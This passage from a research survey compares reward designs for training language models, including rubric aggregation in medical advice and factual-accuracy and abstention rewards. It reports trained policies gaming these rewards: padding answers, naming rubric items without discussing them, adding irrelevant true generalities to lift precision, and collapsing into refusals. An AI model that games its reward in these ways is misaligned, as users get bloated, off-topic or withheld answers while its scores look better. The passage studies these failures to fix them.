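*I<sub>k</sub>* is the group containing criterion *i*, and *W<sub>k</sub>* is the group's total weight. In a plain sum, the rate is the criterion's share of the total weight, no matter how hard the criterion is to meet.

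Suppose the policy meets criterion 1 in 30% of its answers, criterion 2 in 90% and criterion 3 in 80%. Under the sum, a gain of ten percentage points on any of them raises the expected reward by 0.02. Under grouping, the same gain adds 0.043 for criterion 1, but only 0.014 for criterion 2 and 0.016 for criterion 3, so the reward now rises most when the policy improves on the criterion it neglects. But if the policy met each criterion in only 10% of its answers, a ten-point gain on one of them would add less than 0.001 under grouping, and the policy would have almost no incentive to learn any of them.

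### ProRubric

The paper's proposed reward, ProRubric, builds on this grouping. Before training, a language model sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation. It rewrites each group as a short paragraph and adds a failure clause, a condition that fails the whole group whatever else the answer contains. During training, the grader gives one verdict per group.

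One training prompt comes from a person with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 criteria, worth 233 points, become four groups:

| Group | Weight | Fails if the answer, for example, |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising an emergency | 59 | presents the situation as non-urgent |
| Possible causes | 118 | gives only harmless explanations |
| Expected tests | 36 | leaves out scans of both regions |
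| Clear communication | 20 | uses unexplained jargon |

The reward is still a sum across groups, so an answer that presents the accident as non-urgent loses 59 points but can earn the other 174, or 75% of the total. ProRubric therefore still allows compensation, but only between a few large groups.

### What raises the reward before any training

To see what each reward encourages, the team edited the base model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed, in points out of 100. "Grouped" means that the original criteria keep their exact wording but earn credit only when every criterion in a group is met. "Overall mark" is Gunjal and colleagues' implicit aggregation, which gives each answer a single mark from 1 to 10.

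| Edit to the answer | Sum | Grouped | ProRubric | Overall mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 | +1.4 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 | −1.7 |
| Recommend an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 | −4.5 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 | −1.2 |
| Paraphrase, with the same meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

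Paraphrasing alone changes every reward by about one point, so changes of that size mean little. When the criteria are added up, an answer that drops its key advice but names one extra item scores about six points higher. An answer loses no points for including an unnecessary and risky test, because no criterion forbids it.

Grouping criteria removes the gain from naming an item. But deleting the key advice lowers the score only slightly under every aggregation rule, and even ProRubric takes off only 2.2 points. A likely reason is that many of the base model's answers already failed the relevant group, so the deletion could not lower their score for it.

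### Results after training

The team trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical prompts for 300 steps, three times with each main version of the reward. They then used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to grade the models' HealthBench answers on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage uses the criteria written for each prompt. Appropriateness uses 34 general criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. None of these 34 criteria were used in training.

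| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, overall mark | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
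| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, KL penalty 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| Weighted sum, KL penalty 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| ProRubric, KL penalty 0.01 | 48.0 | 30.5 | 4,900 |
| ProRubric, KL penalty 0.04 | 53.6 | 28.4 | 3,300 |

ProRubric gave higher coverage than the weighted sum. It also recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness lost under the sum, but its answers were still far less appropriate than the base model's. With an eight-billion-parameter model, appropriateness was 62.5 before training, 29.5 after training with the weighted sum and 45.8 after training with ProRubric.

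In the case of the feverish baby, the policy trained on the sum answered the parent's five words with 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria. One requires that an emergency referral not be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care. The ProRubric policy wrote 5,277 characters and met both criteria.

ProRubric mainly slows the decline. In a repeat of the experiment, when the criteria were summed, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps and ended at 23.8. With ProRubric, it was still 50.3 at step 50 and ended at 35.3.

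The measured damage also depends on the grader. Doubao-lite, from the same family as the training grader, scored appropriateness at 78.0 before training, 69.8 after training on the sum and 75.9 after ProRubric. On almost half of the physician criteria, Doubao-lite passed the sum-trained policy's answers while DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed them. For the base model's answers, the share was about a quarter. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians nearly as well as physicians agreed with each other (F1 of 0.62 against 0.65), but its agreement was lowest on complex responses (0.45 against 0.57).

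Without a rubric, the graders disagreed on whether ProRubric had improved the model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the base model in 33% of the medical pairs with a clear winner, and GPT-5.6-luna chose it in 80%.

### Which changes made a difference

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points. Rewriting the groups and adding failure clauses recovered only about two more. The failure clauses seem to account for most of that second gain, since ProRubric without them scored 34.5.

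Changing the weights did not help. The team tripled the weight of critical criteria, set the weight of formatting and duplicate criteria to zero and penalised unnecessary tests, but still gave credit for each criterion separately. With these changes, appropriateness was 25.3.

Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter and barely changed appropriateness. ProRubric's answers were much longer than these and scored almost ten points higher, so length alone does not explain the difference between the two rewards. When both policies were limited to 2,048 tokens, a grader without the rubric preferred ProRubric's medical answers in 83% of the pairs with a clear winner. But length could still cause a good part of the loss, because the shortened answers were more than twice as long as the base model's, and the only policies in the table that came close to the base model on appropriateness wrote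 fewer than 5,000 characters.

The team concludes that the KL penalty, which discourages drift from the base model, restores appropriateness only when it stops the policy from learning. That fits the summed reward fairly well, because a strong penalty brought appropriateness back to 49.3 but left a coverage gain of only 1.8 points. ProRubric with a penalty of 0.01, however, kept almost half of its coverage gain and lost only six points of appropriateness, which looks like the best compromise in the table.

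The team also trained a model to imitate answers supplied with RubricHub, each of which had the highest rubric score among six candidates. This model scored 66.3 for appropriateness, well above the base model. Selecting good answers with a rubric therefore seems safer than letting a policy search for ways to raise the score. But imitation also passes on the style of the supplied answers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward.

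### One overall mark or many separate ones

The simplest alternative to the sum, having the grader give one overall mark for the original checklist, did about as well as ProRubric. Appropriateness was 36.7, with almost no variation between runs. On the larger model it was 47.6, slightly above ProRubric's 45.8. This agrees with Gunjal and colleagues' earlier result.

The overall mark can also reflect faults that the rubric leaves out. In the editing test, it fell by 4.5 points when an answer recommended an unnecessary test, although no criterion mentioned such tests. Part of its advantage may therefore come from filling gaps in the rubric rather than from how it combines the criteria, so grouping without rewriting shows the effect of aggregation more clearly.

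An overall mark also has drawbacks. It doesn't show developers which criterion a policy failed, and it gives the grader's own tastes more influence. A single verdict can also carry too little information. When the team merged all of ProRubric's groups into one pass-or-fail item, every answer earned the same reward in about two thirds of the answer groups in training, and GRPO cannot learn from such groups. Coverage fell to 33.5. The 1-to-10 scale probably avoids some of this problem because it can still separate two imperfect answers.

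### Differences between fields

To compare medicine with other fields, the team scored answers to 200 prompts in each field on four general questions: whether the answer deals with the main request first, fits the user's situation, includes only useful material without repetition, and separates supported claims from uncertain ones. The first two columns of numbers show how the average score changed in training. The last two show how editing the base model's answers changed the weighted-sum reward.

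| Field | Change under the sum | Change under ProRubric | Reward for naming an item | Reward for adding unrequested substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

In medicine, a policy can raise its reward by naming things or by adding relevant material that nobody asked for. In science, naming things helps little because the criteria require things like a worked derivation. Of 300 naming edits there, 195 left the reward unchanged. The team attributes the smaller fall in science to the added material alone.

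Writing does not fit this account. Adding extra material raised the writing reward almost as much as the medical one, and it cut the pass rate on the question about useful material by 37.5 points, the largest drop. Yet training made the writing more appropriate. The edits show what a reward encourages, but they evidently do not predict whether the trained answers will be worse. The team leaves open why writing differs. The base model's writing had the lowest score of the four fields, 38.9, so fuller answers may have helped more there.

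The rubrics also differ. Science prompts have about 7.5 criteria each, some of them penalties, while prompts in the other fields have 27 to 32 and no penalties. Four fields are too few to separate the effect of the task from that of the rubric.

Changing only the aggregation helped less in science. Grouping and the overall mark each recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric, so the rewriting matters more there. On ResearchQA, where questions often call for long lists of relevant findings, ProRubric scored slightly below the sum (61.1 against 62.9).

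The science results also help explain why graders disagreed so sharply about that field. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the sum-trained policy's answers in 262 of 300 comparisons, yet at most 1% of the answers it preferred passed its own check for useful, non-repetitive material, compared with 35% to 42% of the base model's answers. When this grader compared whole answers, completeness made up for padding, much as it can in a weighted sum.

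### Other ways to combine criteria

Some criteria make sense only if others hold. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, give the example of credit for using evidence, which an answer should not earn in full if its facts are wrong. Likewise, a penalty for leaving out a medical disclaimer should apply only if the answer gives medical advice. Their method, GEAR, has a language model mark such dependencies before training and then discounts each criterion's score:

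$$q_i=p_i\prod_{j\in \mathrm{Pa}(i)}\bigl(q_j+(1-q_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\bigr)$$

*p<sub>i</sub>* is the grader's score for criterion *i*, Pa(*i*) is the set of criteria it depends on, and *q* is a score after discounting. λ is the share of credit kept when a prerequisite fails. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 when the criterion would not apply at all. If factual accuracy is a strong prerequisite for using evidence, an answer that scores 0.9 for evidence but only 0.1 for accuracy has its evidence score reduced to 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.25.

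The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with each reward and averaged its scores on medical, writing and legal benchmarks. The model averaged 66.4 with the weighted sum and 72.6 with GEAR. With a strict version that removed all credit when a prerequisite failed, it averaged 64.0, lower than with the sum. With randomly placed dependencies, it also scored slightly lower on HealthBench than with the sum, so GEAR's gain does not come just from discounting some criteria. In 250 blind comparisons, people preferred GEAR's answers in 73% of the pairs that weren't ties, but they were judging how well the answers fitted the rubric rather than whether the facts were right.

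Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Focal Reward*, keep the sum but change its weights throughout training, so that criteria the policy already meets count for less:

$$\tilde{w}_k=(1-P_k+\varepsilon)^{\gamma}\,w_k$$

*w<sub>k</sub>* is the original weight, and *P<sub>k</sub>* measures, from 0 to 1, how well the current group's better answers already meet criterion *k*. ε is a small constant. The team sets γ to 2 and rescales the new weights to keep their total the same. If two criteria start with equal weights and have *P* values of 0.9 and 0.4, the harder one ends up with about 36 times the weight of the easier one.

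On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this raised the average over six benchmarks from 43.5 to 45.7. On general tasks, the average score on hard criteria rose from 5.24 to 5.71 out of 10, while the score on easy ones stayed at about 9.5. Answers were 20% shorter than under fixed weights, though still more than twice as long as the base model's. The improvement depended on updating the weights. When the team computed the new weights once and froze them, the average for general tasks was 46.0, about the same as with the original weights (46.1). This may be why the fixed new weights in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* made no difference.

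Two strict rules did worse than the sum in the same experiments. One, which removes the reward from an answer that breaks a hard rule, averaged 40.2. The other, which focuses on the answer's lowest-scoring criterion, averaged 40.6. Together with Lv and colleagues' strict version, these results suggest that all-or-nothing rules are not generally better than adding up. Under such a rule, a grader's mistake on one criterion can cancel credit that the answer deserved on others. ProRubric uses a single verdict for a whole group, which may make it less sensitive to such mistakes, and a version with partial credit for each group did about as well (36.3).

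Strict rules may suit tasks where a program can check the essential criteria. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, use one for questions about images. An answer earns nothing if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two, so points earned elsewhere cannot make up for either. With one set of training data, their model averaged 77.7, compared with 76.4 for standard training with checkable answers. They also changed how the criteria are checked and scored, so the gain cannot be credited to the rule alone.

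Lan trains on one kind of criterion at a time, such as accuracy or completeness, so completeness adds nothing to the reward during the accuracy stage. On HealthBench, this raised Qwen3-4B's score from 0.690 to 0.716, and three other model sizes also improved. The same grader was used for training and for these scores, so part of the gain could be grader error. A later stage could still undo what the model learned in an earlier one.

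Equal weights do not guarantee equal influence either. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that a grader may separate good answers from bad ones by different amounts on different criteria. If its scores run from 0.4 to 0.6 on one criterion and from 0 to 1 on another, the second can move the sum five times as much. To correct this, the paper limits each score to the range between the group's typical low and high values before adding.

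### Missing criteria, no precision term, or the sum itself

There are three explanations for why answers get worse as coverage rises. Mahmoud and colleagues point to faults the rubric omits. Ryu and colleagues say the reward measures how much an answer covers but not how much of its content is needed and true. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the decline to adding separate credits together.

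Gaps in the rubric and the summing of scores are two possible causes of the loss, and they predict different results when the aggregation rule changes but the criteria stay the same. Neither can be the whole cause, because grouping the existing criteria helped without filling any gaps, yet no alternative to the sum came close to undoing the loss.

One further experiment tested both ideas together. The team added a single general criterion to every rubric, asking that the answer respond to the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. These are the appropriateness scores, against 54.1 for the base model:

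| Aggregation | Original criteria | General criterion added |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| Overall mark | 36.7 | 44.1 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

Adding the criterion raised the score by 6 to 8 points, and changing the aggregation raised it by about 9 to 11. Making both changes raised it by nearly the sum of the two gains, as one would expect if the gaps in the rubric and the adding up of criteria were partly separate causes of the lower score. Even then, the policy scored about ten points below the base model.

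The criterion covers almost the same things as the physicians' test, so its benefit is probably overstated. It also made up between a sixth and a third of the rubric's total weight, which may explain why it helped more than the two general criteria in Ryu and colleagues' experiment. It seems to have worked by discouraging padding. Adding terms from the rubric to the base model's answers raised the criterion's failure rate from 54% to 82%, while deleting the key advice raised it only to 57%. The missing criterion was in effect a crude precision term, so the first two explanations overlap.

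Other results also support a mixture of causes. Lv and colleagues wrote the prerequisites into the criteria and still added up the scores. Averaged over two models, this raised the score from 66.5 to 70.2, while GEAR reached 73.3, so better wording alone produced about half of GEAR's gain. Ryu and colleagues found that FORK satisfied 42.9% of absence-based criteria without giving them more weight, compared with 40.4% for the base model and 37.2% for standard training.

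*From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and the grader's verdicts fixed and found that new weights and a hierarchy of criteria brought no consistent improvement in evaluation. The experiment scored existing answers, so it doesn't rule out adding up criteria as a cause of the trade-offs that arise in training. Two scoring rules can rank ordinary answers almost identically and still produce very different policies, because training searches for the unusual answers on which they disagree.

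Together, the explanations account for the incentive to write extra sentences. An extra sentence raises the reward because the sum counts each new point separately, and no criterion or precision term penalises the addition. Grouping weakens this incentive, while FORK adds the missing penalty.

Each method addresses a weakness in the other. FORK's coverage term still lets easy criteria make up for missing advice, and ProRubric's answers were still more than three times as long as the base model's. Neither team trained a policy with both grouped criteria and a precision term.

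## What rewarding factual accuracy does to detail, relevance and refusals

Coverage rewards encourage a model to add content, including content it gets wrong. Several teams have instead rewarded accuracy, by checking each claim in an answer against evidence. These rewards usually lower error rates. But a model can also make fewer errors by giving less detail, keeping to safe generalities, drifting off the question or refusing to answer, and all of these improve a score that measures only accuracy.

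### How a claim-checking reward works

A language model first splits the answer into claims that each state one fact. The system then searches Wikipedia or the web for evidence on each claim, and a language model assesses whether the evidence supports it. Two common versions of this method are FActScore, designed for biographies, and VeriScore, which extracts only verifiable claims and checks them with Google Search. If an answer makes *T* claims and the evidence supports *S* of them, its precision is *S*/*T*.

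Suppose an answer says that paracetamol takes up to an hour to work, has a daily limit of 4 g for adults and kills the flu virus. The evidence supports two of the three claims, so precision is 0.67. The policy could raise it to 1.00 by correcting the last claim. It could also reach 1.00 by keeping only the first claim, saying only that paracetamol is a common medicine, or listing three true facts about aspirin. Plain precision does not penalise the facts about aspirin, but FORK, the reward from Ryu and colleagues, does.

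The checker also makes mistakes, mostly by rejecting true claims. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, had two people label 300 claims. Where they agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Training on these verdicts can therefore reward a policy for dropping true but obscure details along with false ones.

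### Precision, detail and relevance in one reward

At Meta, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, tried to block these shortcuts with a reward of three terms:

$$R=\frac{S}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+S)+\mu\,\mathbb{1}[y\succ y_{\text{ref}}]$$

The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator so that an answer without claims doesn't cause division by zero. The second rewards detail, and the logarithm makes each further supported claim worth less than the one before. The third, meant to keep answers relevant, adds μ if a judge prefers the answer *y* to the base model's answer, *y*<sub>ref</sub>. An answer in the wrong format earns −1.

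The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,000 questions that call for factual answers, all written by a larger model. For 3,000 of them, the base model reasoned in writing and answered ten times, and the team trained it to imitate the most precise answer. They used the other 4,000 for reinforcement learning with a variant of GRPO, sampling four answers per question. VeriScore normally takes about two minutes to score an answer, which is too slow for this training, so they ran its steps in parallel and cut the time to under five seconds.

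The results are averages over six benchmarks. GPT-4o judged the comparisons with the base model.

| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Wins against base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
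| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The model trained on precision and detail had the highest precision and the second-highest number of supported claims, but it lost the most comparisons. According to the team, it had inflated both scores with general statements that were true but barely relevant to the question. With the relevance term, precision was 1.6 points lower and the win rate almost 11 points higher than with the precision reward alone. A larger weight on detail brought the problem back.

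In an early experiment, the model showed an extreme form of the same behaviour. Asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", it replied that he is an immigration attorney, said details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

Supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0 even though the reward contained only precision. Amatya and colleagues attribute this to the 1 in the denominator, which makes the first term grow with the number of claims at a fixed precision. One correct claim scores 0.50, and ten score 0.91. This discourages very short answers, but the effect is tiny at the lengths in the table. At 70% precision, going from 40 claims to 50 adds only about 0.003.

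The formula also contains a stronger incentive. If a new claim has probability *q* of finding support, adding it raises the expected value of the first term whenever

$$q>\frac{S}{T+1}$$

If 28 of an answer's 40 claims are supported, it scores 0.70, and adding any claim that is more than 70% likely to be judged supported will raise that score on average. Ten safe generalities would raise it to 38/50, or 0.76, without removing any errors. This would explain why the reward's detail term also raised precision, a result the paper calls counterintuitive.

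Imitation training alone raised precision to 55.9% but cut supported claims to 17.5. Reinforcement learning with the relevance term then raised both. Another baseline, trained on fixed pairs of more and less precise answers, reached almost the same precision (67.8%) but won only 37.8% of comparisons.

Asked a sample question about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the base model invents a riot that killed 13 patients and lists the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine as a psychiatrist there. The final model leaves out most such inventions and adds the hospital's street address. But it states the address twice and ends with a paragraph of general praise, so higher precision did not make the answer concise.

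Amatya and colleagues could not reproduce the gains. Supported claims in biographies fell from 12.1 to 10.9, and precision rose only from 35.8% to 36.9%. But they trained for a tenth as long as the original team did and updated only a small add-on to the model, so their result is weak evidence about the full method.

They also had a language model remove true claims that did not address the question. In a separate comparison of biographies, removing these claims lowered precision by about 4 points for the trained model and 7 for the base model. On general instructions, it lowered precision by 15 and 13 points, respectively. Irrelevant facts do raise the reward, but this short run did not make them consistently more common.

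### All-or-nothing rewards

*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter rule for long answers. An answer earns 1 if the evidence supports every claim and 0 otherwise, minus small penalties for bad formatting and thin content. Under this rule, a model can't make up for an error by adding safe generalities. But each extra claim is another chance to lose the whole reward, so the rule favours short answers.

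Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, was trained in two ways. In one, only the final answer was checked. In the other, the model also summarised its reasoning, and the summary was checked too. The models were then tested on 100 questions from FActScore and 100 from LongFact, a broader set of factual questions.

| Qwen3-4B | FActScore: correct claims | FActScore: claims per answer | LongFact: correct claims | LongFact: claims per answer |
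|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.7% | 16.6 | 89.9% | 22.6 |
| Final answer checked | 52.2% | 5.2 | 96.2% | 11.2 |
| Summary of reasoning also checked | 75.7% | 8.0 | 97.3% | 14.7 |

The trained models also refused about 30% of the FActScore questions, and the evaluation counts an answer with no claims as correct. The share of correct answers rose from 5.0% to 44.2%, but if none of the refusals made claims, they account for about 30 of those 44 percentage points, and only about one in five of the remaining answers was free of errors.

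Other evaluations treat answers without claims differently, which can change a result greatly. When Amatya and colleagues reproduced a method called FAITH, the model learned to answer in about one word. Its precision on general instructions was 10.1% when they scored answers without claims as zero, and 78.1% when they excluded them.

Wang and colleagues tried three ways to restore detail:

- The penalty for thin content subtracts up to 0.2 when a language model judges that an answer gives no more than the minimum. All the trained models in the table had this penalty, and their answers still became much shorter.
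- A bonus rewarded answers that a judge found more informative than the original model's. This hardly increased the number of claims. The team suspects that the judge kept preferring the shorter answers because the original ones contained so many errors.
- A third term rewarded the number of claims relative to the original answer. The model did write more, but accuracy was the lowest of the three on every long-form benchmark.

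Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, had more success with a gentler version. Their grader compares the whole answer with retrieved documents and gives 0 if it finds any contradiction and 1 otherwise, so a claim that the documents don't mention passes. They also kept a KL penalty, which Wang and colleagues had removed.

In biographies by Qwen3-8B, the number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed (8.8 to 8.6). The score on AlpacaEval, which tests general instructions, went from 54.7 to 53.9. Training with VeriScore as the reward instead lowered the AlpacaEval score to 42.2, and the answers became vaguer.

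The KL penalty matters a great deal here. When the team cut it to a third of its strength in one test, the model wrote very short answers that contained few errors because they contained little information. The all-or-nothing rule also seems to help. A variant that rewarded the share of claims that were not contradicted led the model to write true but less relevant statements, as the argument about safe generalities predicts. However, Wang and colleagues found only a small difference between an all-or-nothing reward and one based on the share of supported claims, so the advantage may depend on the rest of the setup.

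### Rewarding facts the model already knows

A reward can protect detail better if it specifies which facts an answer should contain. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, draw these facts from the model's own knowledge. Their method, KLCF, samples eight answers to each question from the base model, extracts the claims and checks them against Wikipedia. It then removes duplicates and minor points from the supported claims and uses the rest as a checklist.

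During training, each item on the checklist is consistent with the answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. The reward combines three scores:

- Recall is the share of all items that are consistent with the answer.
- Checklist precision is the share of consistent items among those the answer addresses, rightly or wrongly.
- Truthfulness is the average score that a small model gives to all the answer's claims. The team trained this model on claims that Wikipedia supports or refutes, so it can also judge claims outside the checklist.

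If an answer states six of ten facts correctly, gets two wrong and omits two, its recall is 0.60 and its checklist precision is 0.75. The reward also includes smaller terms for general quality, format and length.

The team varied the weights of the three scores when training Qwen2.5-14B. The recall and precision in this table come from LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by 32, capped at 1. The win rates come from LongFact.

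| Weights: recall, checklist precision, truthfulness | Recall | Precision | Wins against base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.661 | 0.435 | – |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.678 | 0.424 | 95.0% |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.695 | 0.490 | 96.4% |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 0.681 | 0.552 | 94.6% |
| 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 0.434 | 0.679 | 49.2% |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.369 | 0.724 | 36.8% |

Rewarding truthfulness alone produces the most precise answers, but they contain far fewer facts and lose most comparisons. When recall gets a quarter of the reward weight, the model gives as much detail as the base model and still gains almost 12 points of precision. Shifting more weight to truthfulness raises precision further, but the answers then contain fewer facts.

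The win rates above 90% mean little on their own, because the base model had not learned to follow instructions and only imitated ten examples. On the instruction-following version of the model, which is a harder test, KLCF raised recall on LongWiki from 0.548 to 0.708 and precision from 0.548 to 0.580.

These gains probably come from better use of existing knowledge, because the base model had already stated every fact on the checklist. The method needs no searches during training. After about 20 hours of preparation, computing the reward took 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 for FActScore. But the method cannot teach a model to answer questions on which all eight of its attempts were wrong.

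In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on a score that combines precision with the number of supported claims, averaged over five benchmarks. Qwen3-8B scored 65.6 before training, 65.2 after training on VeriScore and 65.8 after training on the all-or-nothing reward. These rewards either changed the model little or improved its precision about as much as they reduced its detail. For Llama-3.1-8B, both rewards raised the score from 61.5 to about 68.

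Their alternative teaches the model to judge its own reasoning. They check the claims in each reasoning step and label the step reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrites the answer without the content that came from unreliable steps. Training Qwen3-8B to produce both the labels and the shorter answer raised its score to 69.1. After further training with a larger model as its teacher, it scored 70.6 and its answers were 63% shorter than the originals. Both models gained more from this method than from either reward.

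Answers grew longer when the team changed labels from unreliable to reliable, and shorter when it did the reverse. What the model included therefore depended on the labels.

### What "I don't know" should be worth

On a short factual question, a model that is unsure can't give a partial answer. It has to guess or abstain. If a reward gives *c* for a correct answer, *w* for a wrong one and *a* for abstaining, guessing pays when the probability *p* of being right satisfies

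$$p>\frac{a-w}{c-w}$$

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, use the values 1, −1 and 0, so the model should answer only if it is more likely right than wrong. Other rewards set very different thresholds:

| Reward | Correct | Abstains | Wrong | Guessing pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthRL, correctness only | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0% |
| Wang and colleagues, short questions | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 10% |
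| TruthRL, abstaining penalised | 1 | −0.5 | −1 | 25% |
| TruthRL, standard | 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| KnowRL, correctness term | 2 | 1 | −1 | 67% |
| TruthRL, abstaining rewarded | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 75% |
| Chen, Asai and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

A policy that maximised only the last reward would never answer, because abstaining always earns the full reward. Only the KL penalty counters this, by keeping the policy close to a base model that usually answers.

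The thresholds also don't account for GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. If a group contains only wrong answers and refusals, this division makes a reward difference of 0.1 count as much as a difference of 1. This may help explain why one of Wang and colleagues' models learned to refuse within about 40 steps, well before its accuracy improved much.

Wei and colleagues trained two models on one set of questions and tested them on four, with and without retrieved documents. These are averages over the four sets, before and after training:

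| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no documents | 32.1% → 31.0% | 53.1% → 20.5% | 14.8% → 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no documents | 22.7% → 18.6% | 61.4% → 12.9% | 15.9% → 68.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, documents | 37.7% → 44.4% | 54.1% → 18.8% | 8.2% → 36.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, documents | 38.6% → 37.6% | 46.5% → 14.6% | 14.9% → 47.8% |

Only Llama with documents answered more questions correctly after training. In the other three cases, the whole improvement came from abstaining. Abstentions mostly replaced wrong answers, which fell by 32 to 49 percentage points, while correct answers fell by at most 4. But Llama's accuracy with documents rose higher, to 52.2%, when the reward was for correctness alone, so teaching it to abstain did lose some correct answers.

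The right reward for abstaining depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. On the training benchmark, raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 cut wrong answers from 26.9% to 19.4% and correct ones only from 57.7% to 56.6%. Raising it to 0.5 cut wrong answers by another 3.6 points but correct ones by 6.1. Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is best, but their main score, correct answers minus wrong ones, also counts abstentions as 0. If each abstention counted as half a point, the model trained with 0.5 would score about 52, against 49 for the model trained with 0.

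A reward that is too generous can make a model refuse almost everything. Amatya and colleagues found that KnowRL training collapsed into refusals whenever they used the learning rate in its released code or skipped the initial supervised stage. The model released with KnowRL declines most questions on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. It still scores higher than its base model (5.71 against 2.00), partly because the score excludes refusals.

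A model's refusals may also depend on the prompt. Wang and colleagues trained one model on prompts, half of which told it to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When they tested it without that instruction, its accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero. They recommend that developers include the instruction in the system prompt.

### Better use of knowledge or fewer claims

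A useful test is to compare the number of correct claims with the number that would remain if a model dropped claims at random. Random cuts leave precision unchanged on average, so the number of correct claims falls in proportion to the total. In this table, the figures for Wang and colleagues are the number of claims multiplied by the share that were correct.

| Training and test | Claims per answer | Correct claims | Correct claims after random cuts |
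|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, precision and relevance, six benchmarks | 45.6 → 39.8 | 23.5 → 29.0 | 20.5 |
| Chen, Asai and colleagues, biographies | 30.0 → 13.6 | 8.8 → 8.6 | 4.0 |
| Wang and colleagues, reasoning summary checked, FActScore | 16.6 → 8.0 | 4.8 → 6.1 | 2.3 |
| Same model, LongFact | 22.6 → 14.7 | 20.3 → 14.3 | 13.2 |
| Wang and colleagues, final answer checked, FActScore | 16.6 → 5.2 | 4.8 → 2.7 | 1.5 |

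Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained a model that stated more correct facts in fewer claims, which is the clearest sign in the table of better use of knowledge. The all-or-nothing reward of Chen, Asai and colleagues removed errors and kept nearly all the correct claims. This is also a real gain, because the model had to distinguish its sound claims from its weak ones.

The same method from Wang and colleagues had opposite effects on two benchmarks. On FActScore, where the original model was usually wrong, training added correct claims. On LongFact, where about 90% of claims were already correct, training removed six correct claims along with about two wrong ones, which is little better than removing claims at random. An accuracy reward therefore seems most useful when a model makes many errors, and can do more harm than good when the model makes few.

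For short questions, developers can test whether a model has lost knowledge by not letting it abstain. The model that Chen, Asai and colleagues trained declined to answer 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set about facts of varying popularity. When they required it to answer every question, its accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training. Its knowledge had not changed, and it gave fewer wrong answers because it declined to answer so many questions.

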